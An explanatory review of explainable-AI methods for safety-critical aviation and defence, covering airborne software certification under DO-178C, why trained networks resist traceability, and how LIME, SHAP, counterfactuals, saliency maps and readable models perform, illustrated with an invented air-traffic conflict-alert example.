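# Explaining AI in safety-critical aviation and defence: the methods and what developers, certifiers and operators require

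## Why aviation and defence need AI systems explained

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of AI research that tries to explain why machine-learning models do what they do. These models learn from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A large model can perform well even when nobody, including its developers, can say why it produced a particular output. That is tolerable in many uses, but much less so in a cockpit or a weapon system, where a wrong output can kill people.

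Developers in both fields nevertheless want to use AI. In *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*, Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024) list automatic inspection of aircraft for damage, transcription of controllers' spoken instructions and collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft, and expect large benefits and large risks from each. In defence, Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues study software agents that learn air combat by trial and error in *Towards Global Explainability of Artificial Intelligence Agent Tactics in Close Air Combat*. They argue that such combat requires an understanding of an agent's decisions as well as good performance. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded a programme on explainable AI.

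Civil aviation has a strict way of accounting for what software does, but it works poorly on trained models. Much of the industry's interest in explaining AI comes from this problem.

### How conventional airborne software wins approval

The process begins with hazards, before anyone writes code. Engineers ask what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed or misbehaved, and grade the result by severity. For large aeroplanes the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration or FAA (2024), defines three grades and sets how unlikely each must be:

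| Failure condition | Effect | Required likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, or a significant rise in crew workload | Remote: may happen several times in the life of a number of aircraft of the type |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote: may happen a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type |
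| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: nobody expects it in the life of all aircraft of the type |

A single failure must also never cause a catastrophic condition. Engineers take "extremely improbable" to mean about one in a billion per flight hour or less, according to Sofema Aviation (2024), a training firm.

Software does not wear out, so engineers cannot give it a failure rate as they would a pump. Instead, they control how carefully it is developed. The severity of the failure conditions sets the software's minimum assurance level, from A, for software whose misbehaviour could be catastrophic, to E, which carries no objectives. DO-178C, written jointly by the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE, sets the objectives for each level. In the advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using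 EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts DO-178C as a *means of compliance*, a method the regulator has said it will accept or expects to accept for meeting a regulatory objective. DO-178C is not the only means of compliance, but an *applicant* (the organisation that asks a regulator to approve a system) that uses it should satisfy every objective for the software's level.

Holloway and Graydon (2018) explain what those objectives amount to in *Explicate '78*, a NASA report for the FAA. At level D the applicant must mainly show that the software's high-level requirements properly refine the requirements on the whole system, and that the finished program satisfies those high-level requirements when it runs on its real computer. At level C the applicant must also write low-level requirements, derive the source code from them, check each step against the one before, and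 show that the tests have executed every statement in the program. At level B the tests must also take every decision in the code each way it can go, and the applicant must show many of the objectives "with independence", meaning that someone other than the developer does the checking. Level A extends the independent checks.

As a result, a person can trace the links between hazards, requirements and code in both directions. An engineer can start from a hazard and find the lines of code that guard against it, and an investigator can start from an odd behaviour and find the line responsible and the requirement behind it. Every line in the program should trace back to a requirement. Version control preserves this traceability because, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, only the exact version that has passed its tests may fly.

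The chain has limits even for ordinary software. Holloway and Graydon rewrote DO-178C as an assurance case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. A *safety case* is an assurance case arguing that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They found that DO-178C argues for correctness and leaves safety to a separate assessment, so a program can meet its requirements and still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong. They also found that the guidance seldom gives a reason why a particular set of objectives is enough. The standard against which people measure neural networks therefore rests partly on accumulated engineering judgement, although it does guarantee that someone can read the program.

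### Where a trained network breaks the chain

A neural network consists of a fairly short program that multiplies and adds, and a very large set of numbers, its parameters, that determine what the program computes. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the network's error on example data. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), from the autonomous-flight company Xwing, explains why DO-178C does so little to assure the result. An applicant can easily trace the short program to requirements, but the same code would run both a network that detects aircraft and one that detects runways. The difference is in their millions or billions of parameters, and no engineer can point to one of them and name the requirement it serves.

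The difficulty is that a neural network lacks a readable account of why a given input leads to a given output. If developers freeze the parameters before the system enters service and the code is deterministic, the same input always gives the same output. Gariel and colleagues list five things that determine that output: the training code, the starting parameters, the training data, the code that runs the finished network, and the current input. Only the input changes in flight. A frozen network is therefore as repeatable as any other program, and it is a mistake to attribute the difficulty to unpredictability, as is sometimes done.

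Without an explanation of how an AI system works, confidence in it has to come from testing, which has gaps. Gariel and colleagues compare radar with a camera for spotting other aircraft. Engineers understand the physics of a radar pulse and can model each step from emission to detection. A camera image varies with light, weather and background in ways that nobody can list completely, so developers train a network on examples and then measure how often it is right. There are too many possible images to test them all, and two that look almost identical can produce different outputs. Mathematical proof helps in some cases, and researchers have proved some properties of the small networks that stand in for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Gariel and colleagues judged in 2023 that such proofs scaled badly to the large networks used in computer vision, and pointed out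 that a goal such as "works in any weather" is hard to state as a theorem.

Ordinary development practice does little to fill the gap. According to Bello and colleagues, developers repeat training and evaluation only until measures such as accuracy reach the required value.

Explanation is not necessarily the remedy. Gariel and colleagues reviewed the existing techniques for interpreting networks and found that none makes a network as readable as ordinary software. They proposed keeping the chain but running it through the data. The applicant writes down the conditions in which the model must work, gathers examples that cover them, tracks every version of every dataset and model, and tests the final network on data that was not used in its development. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a related approach with *learning assurance*, its process for showing that developers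 properly specified, trained and verified a model. Both approaches depend on the *operational design domain* (ODD), the range of conditions in which a model is meant to work and has been shown to work. EASA also asks for explanations, but how much they add once the data and tests are in order still has to be shown.

The difference is also smaller at level D, where an applicant tests the finished program against its high-level requirements without tracing source code, which is close to how one would test a neural network. The difficulties start at level C and increase with the danger a failure would pose.

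### A conflict alert as a worked example

A hypothetical tool for air traffic controllers helps define the vocabulary. It gives each pair of aircraft on converging paths a score between 0 and 1, based on two inputs, the predicted miss distance in nautical miles and the time to closest approach in minutes. It raises an alert when the score is above 0.5. All the numbers are invented.

| Miss distance (nautical miles) | Time to closest approach (minutes) | Score | Alert |
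|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0.05 | No |
| 4 | 12 | 0.25 | No |
| 10 | 3 | 0.10 | No |
| 6 | 3 | 0.45 | No |
| 4 | 3 | 0.85 | Yes |

The case to explain is the last one, (4, 3). The effect of each input depends on the other. Cutting the time from twelve minutes to three adds 0.60 to the score when the aircraft will pass 4 miles apart, but only 0.05 when they will pass 10 miles apart. Telling the controller that "the short time caused the alert" therefore leaves out the other cause, the short distance between the aircraft when they pass.

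A programmer could have produced the same alerts with one line of code that triggers an alert when the miss distance is under 5 miles and the time is under 5 minutes. That line would trace to a requirement, and a controller could check it in their head. It is a *white-box model*, which is simple enough for a person to follow directly. A small decision tree is another example. If the scores came from a large neural network instead, the tool would rely on a *black-box model*, whose workings a person cannot follow from input to output.

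A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate technique applied to the network after training. If the technique uses only the model's inputs and outputs, it is *model-agnostic* and works on any model. Here, such a technique could use only rows like those in the table, though it could run the network to produce as many more as needed. A *local explanation* covers one output, such as the alert at (4, 3), and a *global explanation* covers the model as a whole.

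One common technique is to train a simpler model, called a *surrogate model*, to imitate the complex one, and then read the simpler model instead. Suppose this produced the one-line rule above. The rule agrees with the network on all five alerts, but it doesn't show that (6, 3), at 0.45, came close to an alert while (10, 3) did not. Five agreements also don't show what the network does at 5.5 miles and 4 minutes. An explanation's *fidelity* is how closely it matches what the model computes, and a tidy explanation can have very low fidelity.

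### Explanation, accuracy and trust

A faithful explanation of the alert at (4, 3) does not show whether the alert was right. Accuracy is how well a model's outputs match the world, and fidelity is how well an explanation matches the model. If a faulty sensor reported 4 miles when the true figure was 9, a perfectly faithful explanation would describe how the network arrived at a false alarm, which would help an engineer looking for the fault.

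Accuracy and ease of checking can also conflict when developers choose a model. Li, King and Jennions (2025), in *Intelligent multi-fault diagnosis for a simplified aircraft fuel system*, found that a neural network could diagnose faults with high accuracy, while a decision tree was slightly less accurate but gave results that engineers could more easily check against their own expectations. Because the study covered only one simplified fuel system, it doesn't establish how much accuracy is usually lost, and none is lost in the conflict alert, which has only five points.

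Explanations may also affect trust, which is an attitude of the person using the system. Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a survey from Cranfield University and the Swedish defence company Saab, argue that the opacity of large networks makes mutual understanding and trust between people and autonomous systems more important. Bernard, Perello-March and colleagues (2024), in *A User-Centered Ontology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, expect authorities to require explainable decision aids to support trust, safety, situation awareness (a crew's grasp of what is going on around them) and appropriate use. Appropriate use is probably the safest aim, because a good explanation of a bad model ought to reduce trust in it, and a persuasive explanation that doesn't accurately reflect how a model works may lead people to trust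 it more than they should.

### Kinds of method and kinds of audience

Sutthithatip, Perinpanayagam and Aslam (2022) surveyed methods of explaining AI for a conference of aerospace engineers in *(Explainable) Artificial Intelligence in Aerospace Safety-Critical Systems*. They considered how well white-box AI, black-box AI, model-agnostic methods, fuzzy logic and knowledge graphs each support explanation. *Fuzzy logic* uses rules over graded categories, so that a statement such as "the aircraft is close" can be partly true. A *knowledge graph* stores facts as linked entities, for example "engine A is fitted to aircraft B". They reviewed known approaches and compared degrees of explainability with a US intelligence directive. They mention no experiment in their abstract, either on flight data or with pilots, so their ranking of the methods is an informed opinion about what ought to work.

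The five classes also differ in kind. "White-box" and "black-box" describe a model, "model-agnostic" describes a technique applied to a model, and fuzzy logic and knowledge graphs are ways of representing knowledge. The classes can overlap, since a fuzzy system is a white box if it has six rules, though it may not be if it has six hundred. Black-box AI is what needs explaining, so only the other four classes might provide an explanation.

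The survey also sets out requirements for explanations from the standpoint of creators, guarantors and interpreters. In aviation and defence, the creators are the developers. The guarantors are the certifiers who vouch for a system. Accident investigators fit best in this group, since they ask afterwards whether the system behaved as approved. The interpreters are the operators (pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and military users) who have to act on an output. EASA divides these needs slightly differently, into *development and post-operations explainability*, which covers what engineers, certifiers and investigators need explained, and *operational explainability*, which covers what the person using the system needs before, during or after the task.

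These people want to know different things when they see the alert at (4, 3). A developer may wonder why the score falls so steeply between 4 and 6 miles, and whether the training data had few examples in that range. A certifier is less concerned with this alert than with whether the tool behaves sensibly across its whole ODD. The controller has three minutes and needs to know whether to turn an aircraft.

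Three audiences may be too few. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) cites an earlier division into six, which separates the person who operates a system from the one who makes decisions based on its output, and includes the people those decisions affect and the people whose data trained the model. A controller both operates the system and makes the decisions. Passengers are affected by those decisions, but the aerospace survey has no category for them.

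According to *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems* (2021), most attempts to list what each audience needs look reasonable but have been "largely speculative". The playbook instead draws on interviews with experienced professionals, some of them former military. The results, published as *Explainable AI* (2023), suggest that to form a satisfactory picture of how a system works, people need access to engineers and vendors they trust as well as an explanation on a screen. A controller cannot get that access in the middle of a shift, though a certifier can arrange it.

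## Explaining a trained model after the fact: LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals and saliency maps

LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known post-hoc methods, score each input by its influence on a single output. A counterfactual describes a change to the inputs that would have altered the output. All three are model-agnostic. A saliency map shades each part of an image, or each cell in a table of sensor readings, by how strongly it affects the output. Many saliency methods use the inner workings of a neural network.

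### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple linear surrogate model around one case. Each input adds to the surrogate's score at a constant rate. The surrogate has to match the original model only near that case. Narayan and Martin (2026) set out the procedure in *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*.

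LIME takes a case *x*, such as the alert at (4, 3), and makes many altered copies *z* by randomly changing some of the inputs. It runs the model *f* on every copy and records the outputs. Each copy then receives a weight that shrinks with its distance from *x*:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - z\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has a weight of only 0.02. LIME next looks for the linear model *g*, with coefficients *w*, that makes this quantity as small as possible:

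$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The sum penalises disagreement between *g* and *f*, mainly close to *x*. The last term penalises large coefficients and drives many of them to zero, which keeps the explanation short. Finally, LIME keeps the few inputs with the largest coefficients and fits a linear model to those alone, whose coefficients are the explanation.

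For the conflict alert, the result depends on σ. Suppose the copies vary only the miss distance and hold the time at 3 minutes. If the neighbourhood extends no further than 6 miles, the score falls from 0.85 to 0.45 between 4 and 6 miles, or 0.20 per mile. If the rows at 4, 6 and 10 miles have equal weight, the best-fitting line falls by only 0.12 per mile, though neither fit contains a mistake. Narayan and Martin give the common setting for σ as 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs, which does not depend on the distances that matter to a controller.

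*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, describes a trade-off between how closely a surrogate matches the model it explains, how large a region it covers and how simple it is. Linear surrogates are among the simplest, so on a sharply curved model they must either cover a small region or fit badly.

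### SHAP

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The rule considers every order in which the players could join the game, notes how much each adds on joining, and takes the average. In SHAP the players are the model's inputs. The payoff is the difference between the output for the case and the output for a *baseline*, a reference case that stands for the inputs being absent. With *M* inputs in a set *N*, the share of input *i* is

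$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *f*(*S*) is the output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

The conflict alert has two inputs and so only two orders. With a baseline of 10 miles and 12 minutes, which scores 0.05, the calculation for the alert at (4, 3) is:

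| Order of change | Added by miss distance | Added by time |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, then time | 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60 |
| Time, then distance | 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Average | 0.475 | 0.325 |

The two shares add up to 0.80, the difference between 0.85 and 0.05. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that LIME's coefficients do not add up to a known total in this way, which makes it hard to check that they leave nothing out.

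The shares change with the baseline. If the reference case is 4 miles and 12 minutes, its miss distance is the same as in the alert, so distance receives 0 and time receives the whole difference of 0.60. A controller who saw the first explanation would think the short distance was the main cause of the alert, and one who saw the second would think it played no part. Both explanations follow the formula correctly, but the first compares the alert with two aircraft that will pass far apart with plenty of time, and the second compares it with the same close pass nine minutes earlier.

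SHAP usually replaces an absent input with its average over a background dataset, so the choice of dataset determines what the input is compared with. The same alert could get a different explanation if the background data came from a quiet sector rather than a busy one.

The shares also hide how the inputs work together. Shortening only the distance from (10, 12) adds 0.20, and shortening only the time adds 0.05. Shortening both adds 0.80, so 0.55 comes only from the combination. SHAP splits that 0.55 equally between the two inputs, giving 0.475 for distance and 0.325 for time, which look like two separate causes.

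An extension, SHAP interaction values, recovers the combined effect, giving 0.20 for distance, 0.05 for time and 0.55 for the pair. Narayan and Martin calculated such values for a simulated spacecraft with a failing thruster. They found a slightly raised interaction between the commanded thrust and the force actually applied along the same axis, the two quantities that differ when a thruster is faulty. These explanations are longer, since a model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs.

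### Counterfactuals

*The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems* (Cantero, Galafate and colleagues, 2024) describes counterfactuals as an analysis of what would have to change in a case for the model to predict something different. A counterfactual for the conflict alert is "There would have been no alert if the aircraft had been due to pass 6 miles apart." The row at (6, 3) scores 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.5. The statement needs no baseline or coefficients, and it uses a unit that controllers work with every day.

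This counterfactual is also only one of several true ones, since there would have been no alert with 12 minutes to go either. To report the smallest change, a method needs a rule for how many minutes count as much as a mile, and the model does not supply one. Some changes may also be impossible in the air. Turning an aircraft to widen the miss distance also alters the time to closest approach, so the crew may be unable to reach 6 miles with exactly 3 minutes left.

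The score crosses 0.5 somewhere between 4 and 6 miles, but the five rows do not show where, so the 6-mile figure is not a limit. A 6-mile pass could also be unsafe without triggering an alert, since the tool may be wrong.

### Looking inside an image network

Engineers with access to a network's internals can use explanation methods that draw on more than its inputs and outputs. CoDANN II, a report by EASA and Daedalean based on work in 2020 and 2021, reviews these methods for camera systems. Their earlier report, from 2020, studied a camera-based landing aid. CoDANN II studies a system that detects other aircraft, and its examples come from networks that do this in images.

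These are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of numbers, called filters, across a picture and pass the results to further layers of filters. The simplest way to look inside one is to display its filters as images. One of the aircraft detectors has 32 filters in its first layer, each 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, which fit on a page. Deeper layers are much harder to display. A single layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, has 384 filters, each 256 channels deep. Noisy filters may be a sign that a network needs more training, but Cima and colleagues warn that tidy ones do not prove that training succeeded. They treat the display as a sanity check with little value as an explanation.

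Engineers can also look for *maximally activating inputs*, the images that produce the highest value of some quantity in the network, such as its score for "helicopter". They can run existing images through the network and keep those with the highest values, though Cima and colleagues expect ordinary testing to have caught any error that this reveals. They can also generate new images by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels to raise the chosen quantity, with a penalty for unnatural pictures. Generated images can expose an unwanted shortcut, such as a manufacturer's logo raising the score for "helicopter". They can also mislead, because different settings produce very different images and researchers tend to publish the ones that are easiest to read. In CoDANN II, an image generated to maximise the score for "background" still contained a small object resembling a helicopter,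 because other parts of the detector's output had influenced the process.

Saliency maps explain one output at a time. A gradient map shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. An occlusion map shows how far the output drops as a blank patch slides across the image, and producing it requires no access to the model's internals. In one example, the predicted probability of a helicopter took values such as 1.00, 0.99 and 0.91 as the patch moved. LIME can produce a similar map by greying out groups of neighbouring pixels.

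Such maps can reveal that a model relies on the wrong evidence. LIME's developers trained a small classifier to distinguish dogs from wolves. When it labelled a husky as a wolf, the map highlighted the snow in the background. One aircraft detector in CoDANN II labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included the R66, a helicopter whose rotor sits on a cone-like part. The resemblance may plausibly explain the error, though Cima and colleagues report no test of this. They suggest that a saliency map could show which pixels trigger such a detection, and that images producing similar activity inside the network could show whether the error is systematic.

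However, a convincing saliency map may have little to do with the model. Cima and colleagues cite 2018 experiments in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from trained and untrained networks, then compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled ones. A map that explains a network should differ in both comparisons. Simple gradient maps passed, as did Grad-CAM, which uses activity in a network's later layers. Guided backpropagation, which adjusts the gradient method to give cleaner pictures, failed.

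For this reason Cima and colleagues want developers to set requirements before they choose a technique. A map should change when the network is untrained or the labels are shuffled, and it should not use the correct answer. On the development images it should also be strongest around the objects. This last requirement can lead developers to miss a fault. If a network recognises helicopters by the sky around them, a faithful map will highlight the sky, and a developer applying the requirement would reject that map.

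Saliency maps help least when a detector misses an aircraft, which can lead to a collision and so may be more dangerous than a false detection. Most methods explain why a detector found something, and a map of an empty result is hard to interpret. Cima and colleagues regard a magnified crop of the camera image as clear proof of a detection, since a pilot can see whether it contains an aircraft. When the system detects nothing, they suggest showing engineers the parts of the image where its confidence came closest to the threshold.

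CoDANN II gives all these methods a supporting role. It explains the system as a whole through learning assurance, using the data and statistical evidence about performance. The explanation methods help engineers look for signs that a network relies on patterns in the data that will not hold in service.

### A route-planning agent and its no-fly zone

Saliency maps also work on ordinary numerical inputs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) applies them to an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The agent steers one aircraft across a square of 40 by 40 nautical miles, from a fixed point at the top to a fixed target at the bottom. A circular no-fly zone with a radius of 5 miles lies in the centre. Only the initial heading varies between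 episodes.

At each step the agent turns 5 degrees left or right, or holds its heading. A neural network estimates each action's Q-value, the total future reward expected after taking it, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. The network has six inputs: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. Mehmeti and colleagues measured saliency as the gradient of the highest Q-value with respect to each input.

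Mehmeti and colleagues describe one sample episode in which the aircraft reached the target without entering the zone. The zone's coordinates had the highest saliency between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed the edge of the zone. The target then had the highest saliency until the episode ended at step 315. They interpret this as the agent shifting its priority from safety to reaching its goal.

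The experiment cannot support that interpretation because the zone never moved. Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and adds a constant. A coordinate that is always 20 contributes 20 times its weight, which is another constant. Training can adjust that constant, but it includes no examples in which the coordinate is 15 or 25. The gradient still has a value because the weights are not zero, and it rises and falls along the route as the other inputs change which units are active. The gradient shows that the Q-value would change if the coordinate changed, but not that the new value would make sense.

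An agent that had learned to detour around the middle of the map using only its own position could produce the same pattern. The choice of gradient is also a problem, because an input that raises all three Q-values equally has high saliency but doesn't affect which way the aircraft turns. The gradient of the difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions would come closer to explaining the turn.

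A direct test would be to train the agent with zones in many positions, then place one somewhere new and see whether the route changes accordingly. Mehmeti and colleagues call their use of saliency preliminary, and plan to add counterfactuals and more realistic traffic. A counterfactual such as "the agent would have turned right had the zone been 5 miles further west" would be useful to a controller, but only if the agent had been trained with zones in different positions.

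### Tests on engines and spacecraft

Vehicle health monitoring uses sensor data to detect faults and predict failures, and engineers can often find out later what went wrong. That makes it a better setting for testing explanations, though some of the work that reviewers cite contains no such test. *Opportunities for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Aerospace Predictive Maintenance* (Shukla, Fan and Jennions, 2020) is a position paper with no experiment, although Cantero and colleagues describe it as an application of methods like LIME or SHAP to neural networks for aircraft health management. Shukla and colleagues list existing methods and propose scoring each on eleven properties, including stability, consistency and closeness to the model. The scores in their table are illustrative and are for unnamed models.

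In *Explainable Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry*, Cuéllar, Santos and colleagues (2024) tested a detector on real data from two NASA datasets. Of the anomalies it flagged, 95.3% were genuine, and it missed none. The researchers then analysed why it had flagged particular cases, using LIME according to Cantero and colleagues. These figures measure the detector's performance, so they are not evidence that the explanations were right.

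Narayan and Martin scored the explanations themselves by creating faults whose cause they knew. They simulated a spacecraft with six thrusters and three reaction wheels (spinning wheels that turn the craft), and weakened one type of actuator along one axis for part of each run. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to detect the faults from telemetry. For each fault the model detected correctly, LIME and SHAP ranked the inputs by influence. They counted an input as correct if it was the command to the faulty part or that part's actual output.

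They ran 1,000 test flights in each of three scenarios. In the first, the craft only turned. In the other two, it approached another spacecraft, starting from the same conditions each time in one scenario and from random conditions in the other.

| Scenario | LIME ranks a correct input first | SHAP ranks a correct input first | Detector's F1 score, easier cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | 45% | 41% | 0.66 |
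| Approach, same start | 36% | 49% | 0.83 |
| Approach, random start | 27% | 32% | 0.48 |

The F1 score combines missed faults and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. Both methods do better when a correct input only has to rank in the top three. LIME then succeeds 73% of the time and SHAP 82% with the same start, compared with 60% and 64% with random starts. Narayan and Martin conclude that both methods produce high-quality explanations, especially for severe faults. That conclusion seems too favourable if an engineer would inspect the top-ranked part first. In the turning scenario, the detector had at most six inputs, two of them correct, so a random ranking would put a correct one first at least a third of the time.

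The scores also measure how well the detector and the explanation together locate a fault. If the forest detected a thruster fault from a drift in position, a faithful explanation would name position, and Narayan and Martin would mark it wrong. SHAP's scores rose and fell with the detector's, which they take as a sign that SHAP is more faithful to the model than LIME. This also means SHAP is likely to point to the wrong part when the detector is poor.

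Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, tested fidelity more directly on NASA's simulated turbofan data. Their networks predict remaining useful life, the number of operating cycles before an engine fails, from the last 30 cycles of sensor readings. They ranked every reading by its supposed importance, replaced the top 20% with average values and measured how much the prediction changed. If the ranking is faithful, the prediction should change a lot.

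With occlusion, the prediction moved by 35.3 cycles on average over 40 engines. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input, it moved by 35.8. These are large changes for a network whose typical error was 15.5 cycles. With attention weights, which a Transformer uses to combine information from different moments, the prediction moved by only 12.6 cycles. Nguyen and colleagues advise maintenance engineers against using attention to identify a sensor. The advice is sound, since their attention maps distinguish moments but give every sensor the same value. The gap in the scores is harder to interpret because they tested attention on a Transformer and the other two methods on a different type of network.

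Some engineers already act on attributions like these. *A model agnostic eXplainable AI based fuzzy framework* (2025) uses SHAP on the same NASA data to choose which engine sensors to monitor, aiming to sort engines into similar maintenance groups with 70% less data. In *Integrating explainable AI into two-tier ML models*, Kadripathi, Perrusquia and colleagues (2025) apply explanation techniques to landing-gear faults. Their system also estimates missing sensor readings, so a sensor's high score could come from an estimated reading rather than a measured one.

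A good attribution also does not establish the physical cause, which a mechanic has to confirm by inspecting the part. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of network security, notes that SHAP and LIME describe associations within a model and do not establish causes. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model can only suggest hypotheses about the world, and that these hypotheses need outside evidence.

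### Objections and replies

**Instability.** LIME relies on random copies, so two runs on the same case can produce different explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns of this for individual patients, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) also traces instability to the choice of neighbourhood. Drawing more copies reduces the random variation, but the explanation still depends on the neighbourhood width σ. Fixing the random seed makes every run give the same answer, but this only hides the variation. For decision trees, a version of SHAP called TreeSHAP avoids sampling by calculating the shares directly.

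Retraining causes a different kind of instability. Nguyen and colleagues found that adding slight noise to the sensor readings barely changed the rankings, with a correlation of 0.98 between old and new, but training the same network again from a different random start lowered the correlation to 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. The two networks may compute different things, in which case faithful explanations of them should differ. This is not a problem for a certifier who wants to understand only the frozen version that will fly, but it is for an airline deciding which sensors to remove, because the next version of the model may rely on different ones.

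LIME, SHAP and occlusion all change some inputs while holding others fixed, which can produce combinations that never occur in practice. In Narayan and Martin's spacecraft, a healthy thruster's output follows its command. Replacing the command with an average while keeping the output creates a mismatch, which is what a fault looks like in the data. The explanation then depends partly on how the model responds to such inputs. Nguyen and colleagues' fidelity test has the same weakness, because it makes an engine's readings jump to average values for a few cycles, and no engine in the training data does that.

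Defenders of these methods can answer that the aim is to describe the model, which gives an output for any input, realistic or not. That is reasonable for a developer looking for hidden flaws. For a mechanic, it would be better to change related inputs together or substitute readings from real flights, although the explanation then gives less information about each input on its own.

*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) reports that different methods applied to the same data can give very different explanations. On the conflict alert, LIME gives a rate of change near 4 miles, SHAP gives shares of a difference from a baseline, and the counterfactual gives one change that would cancel the alert. All three can be correct, because they measure different things. But the user has to know which quantity is on the screen, and a bar chart of "importance" does not make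 that clear. The disagreement also lets developers try several methods and present the most reassuring result. Gyevnar and colleagues want agreed measures of explanation quality, defined for each audience, so that people can compare methods.

An exact SHAP calculation on an arbitrary model can be slow because it must consider every combination of inputs. Two inputs have four combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Nguyen and colleagues left out KernelSHAP, a version that works on any model by sampling combinations, because running it on every sensor at every moment would have taken too long. *L-XAIDS* (2025), a system for detecting network intrusions, uses LIME partly because SHAP is slow on data with many inputs. By contrast, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that LIME requires more computation than SHAP.

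The type of model being explained accounts for most of the conflict. TreeSHAP is fast because it exploits the structure of decision trees, while LIME has to generate altered copies of the input and fit a new surrogate for every case. TreeSHAP does not work on neural networks, so their developers have to approximate SHAP values, reduce the number of inputs or use gradients. A slow calculation is acceptable for engineers investigating a fault on the ground but not for a controller with three minutes to act.

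## Models that can be read directly: trees, rules and additive models

Explanations from LIME, SHAP and saliency maps do not fully match the model they describe. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing a white-box model, usually a decision tree, rule list or additive model, whose calculation also serves as its explanation. Such a model has to be small enough to read and accurate enough to use, and these two requirements can conflict.

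### How the models work

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the inputs. Each result leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds the output. For the conflict alert, a tree could test whether the miss distance is below 5 miles and, if so, whether the time is below 5 minutes. This tree has three leaves, only one of which triggers an alert. A rule list puts the same logic into ordered rules, and the first rule that fits a case gives the output: if the distance is 5 miles or more, no alert; otherwise, if the time is 5 minutes or more, no alert; otherwise, alert.

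A generalised additive model has a separate curve for each input and adds up the values read off the curves. *InterpretML* (2019), which presents an open-source package for readable models, gives the form as

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here *E*[*y*] is the predicted output, β₀ is a constant and *f*ⱼ is the curve for input *j*. The function *g* converts the prediction to a scale where the contributions add up, such as log-odds for a probability. An engineer can plot every curve and read off what each input contributed to a particular output.

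A purely additive model fails when the effect of one input depends on another, as in the conflict alert. If such a model matches the network at (10, 12), (4, 12) and (10, 3), it scores (4, 3) at only 0.30 and gives no alert, because it leaves out the 0.55 that comes from the combination. Adding on the log-odds scale raises the score only to 0.41. One term for the pair of inputs would correct this, and the package's Explainable Boosting Machine includes such terms. It learns its curves in very small steps, cycling through the inputs one at a time. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to that of XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

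### When a readable model becomes too large to read

Cantero and colleagues, in the aerospace review from the previous section, give three tests for a transparent model. A person should be able to work through it by hand (*simulatability*), understand each part, including the inputs (*decomposability*), and follow how it gets from an input to an output (*algorithmic transparency*). The conflict-alert tree passes all three, but larger models may not.

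*SPOT* (2025), a paper on training trees for control tasks, counts a tree as simulatable only if its size is limited. A tree with nine tests on every path has 512 leaves. Anyone can still follow one path, so the tree gives a good local explanation, but hardly anyone could keep all 512 paths in mind and say how the model behaves as a whole.

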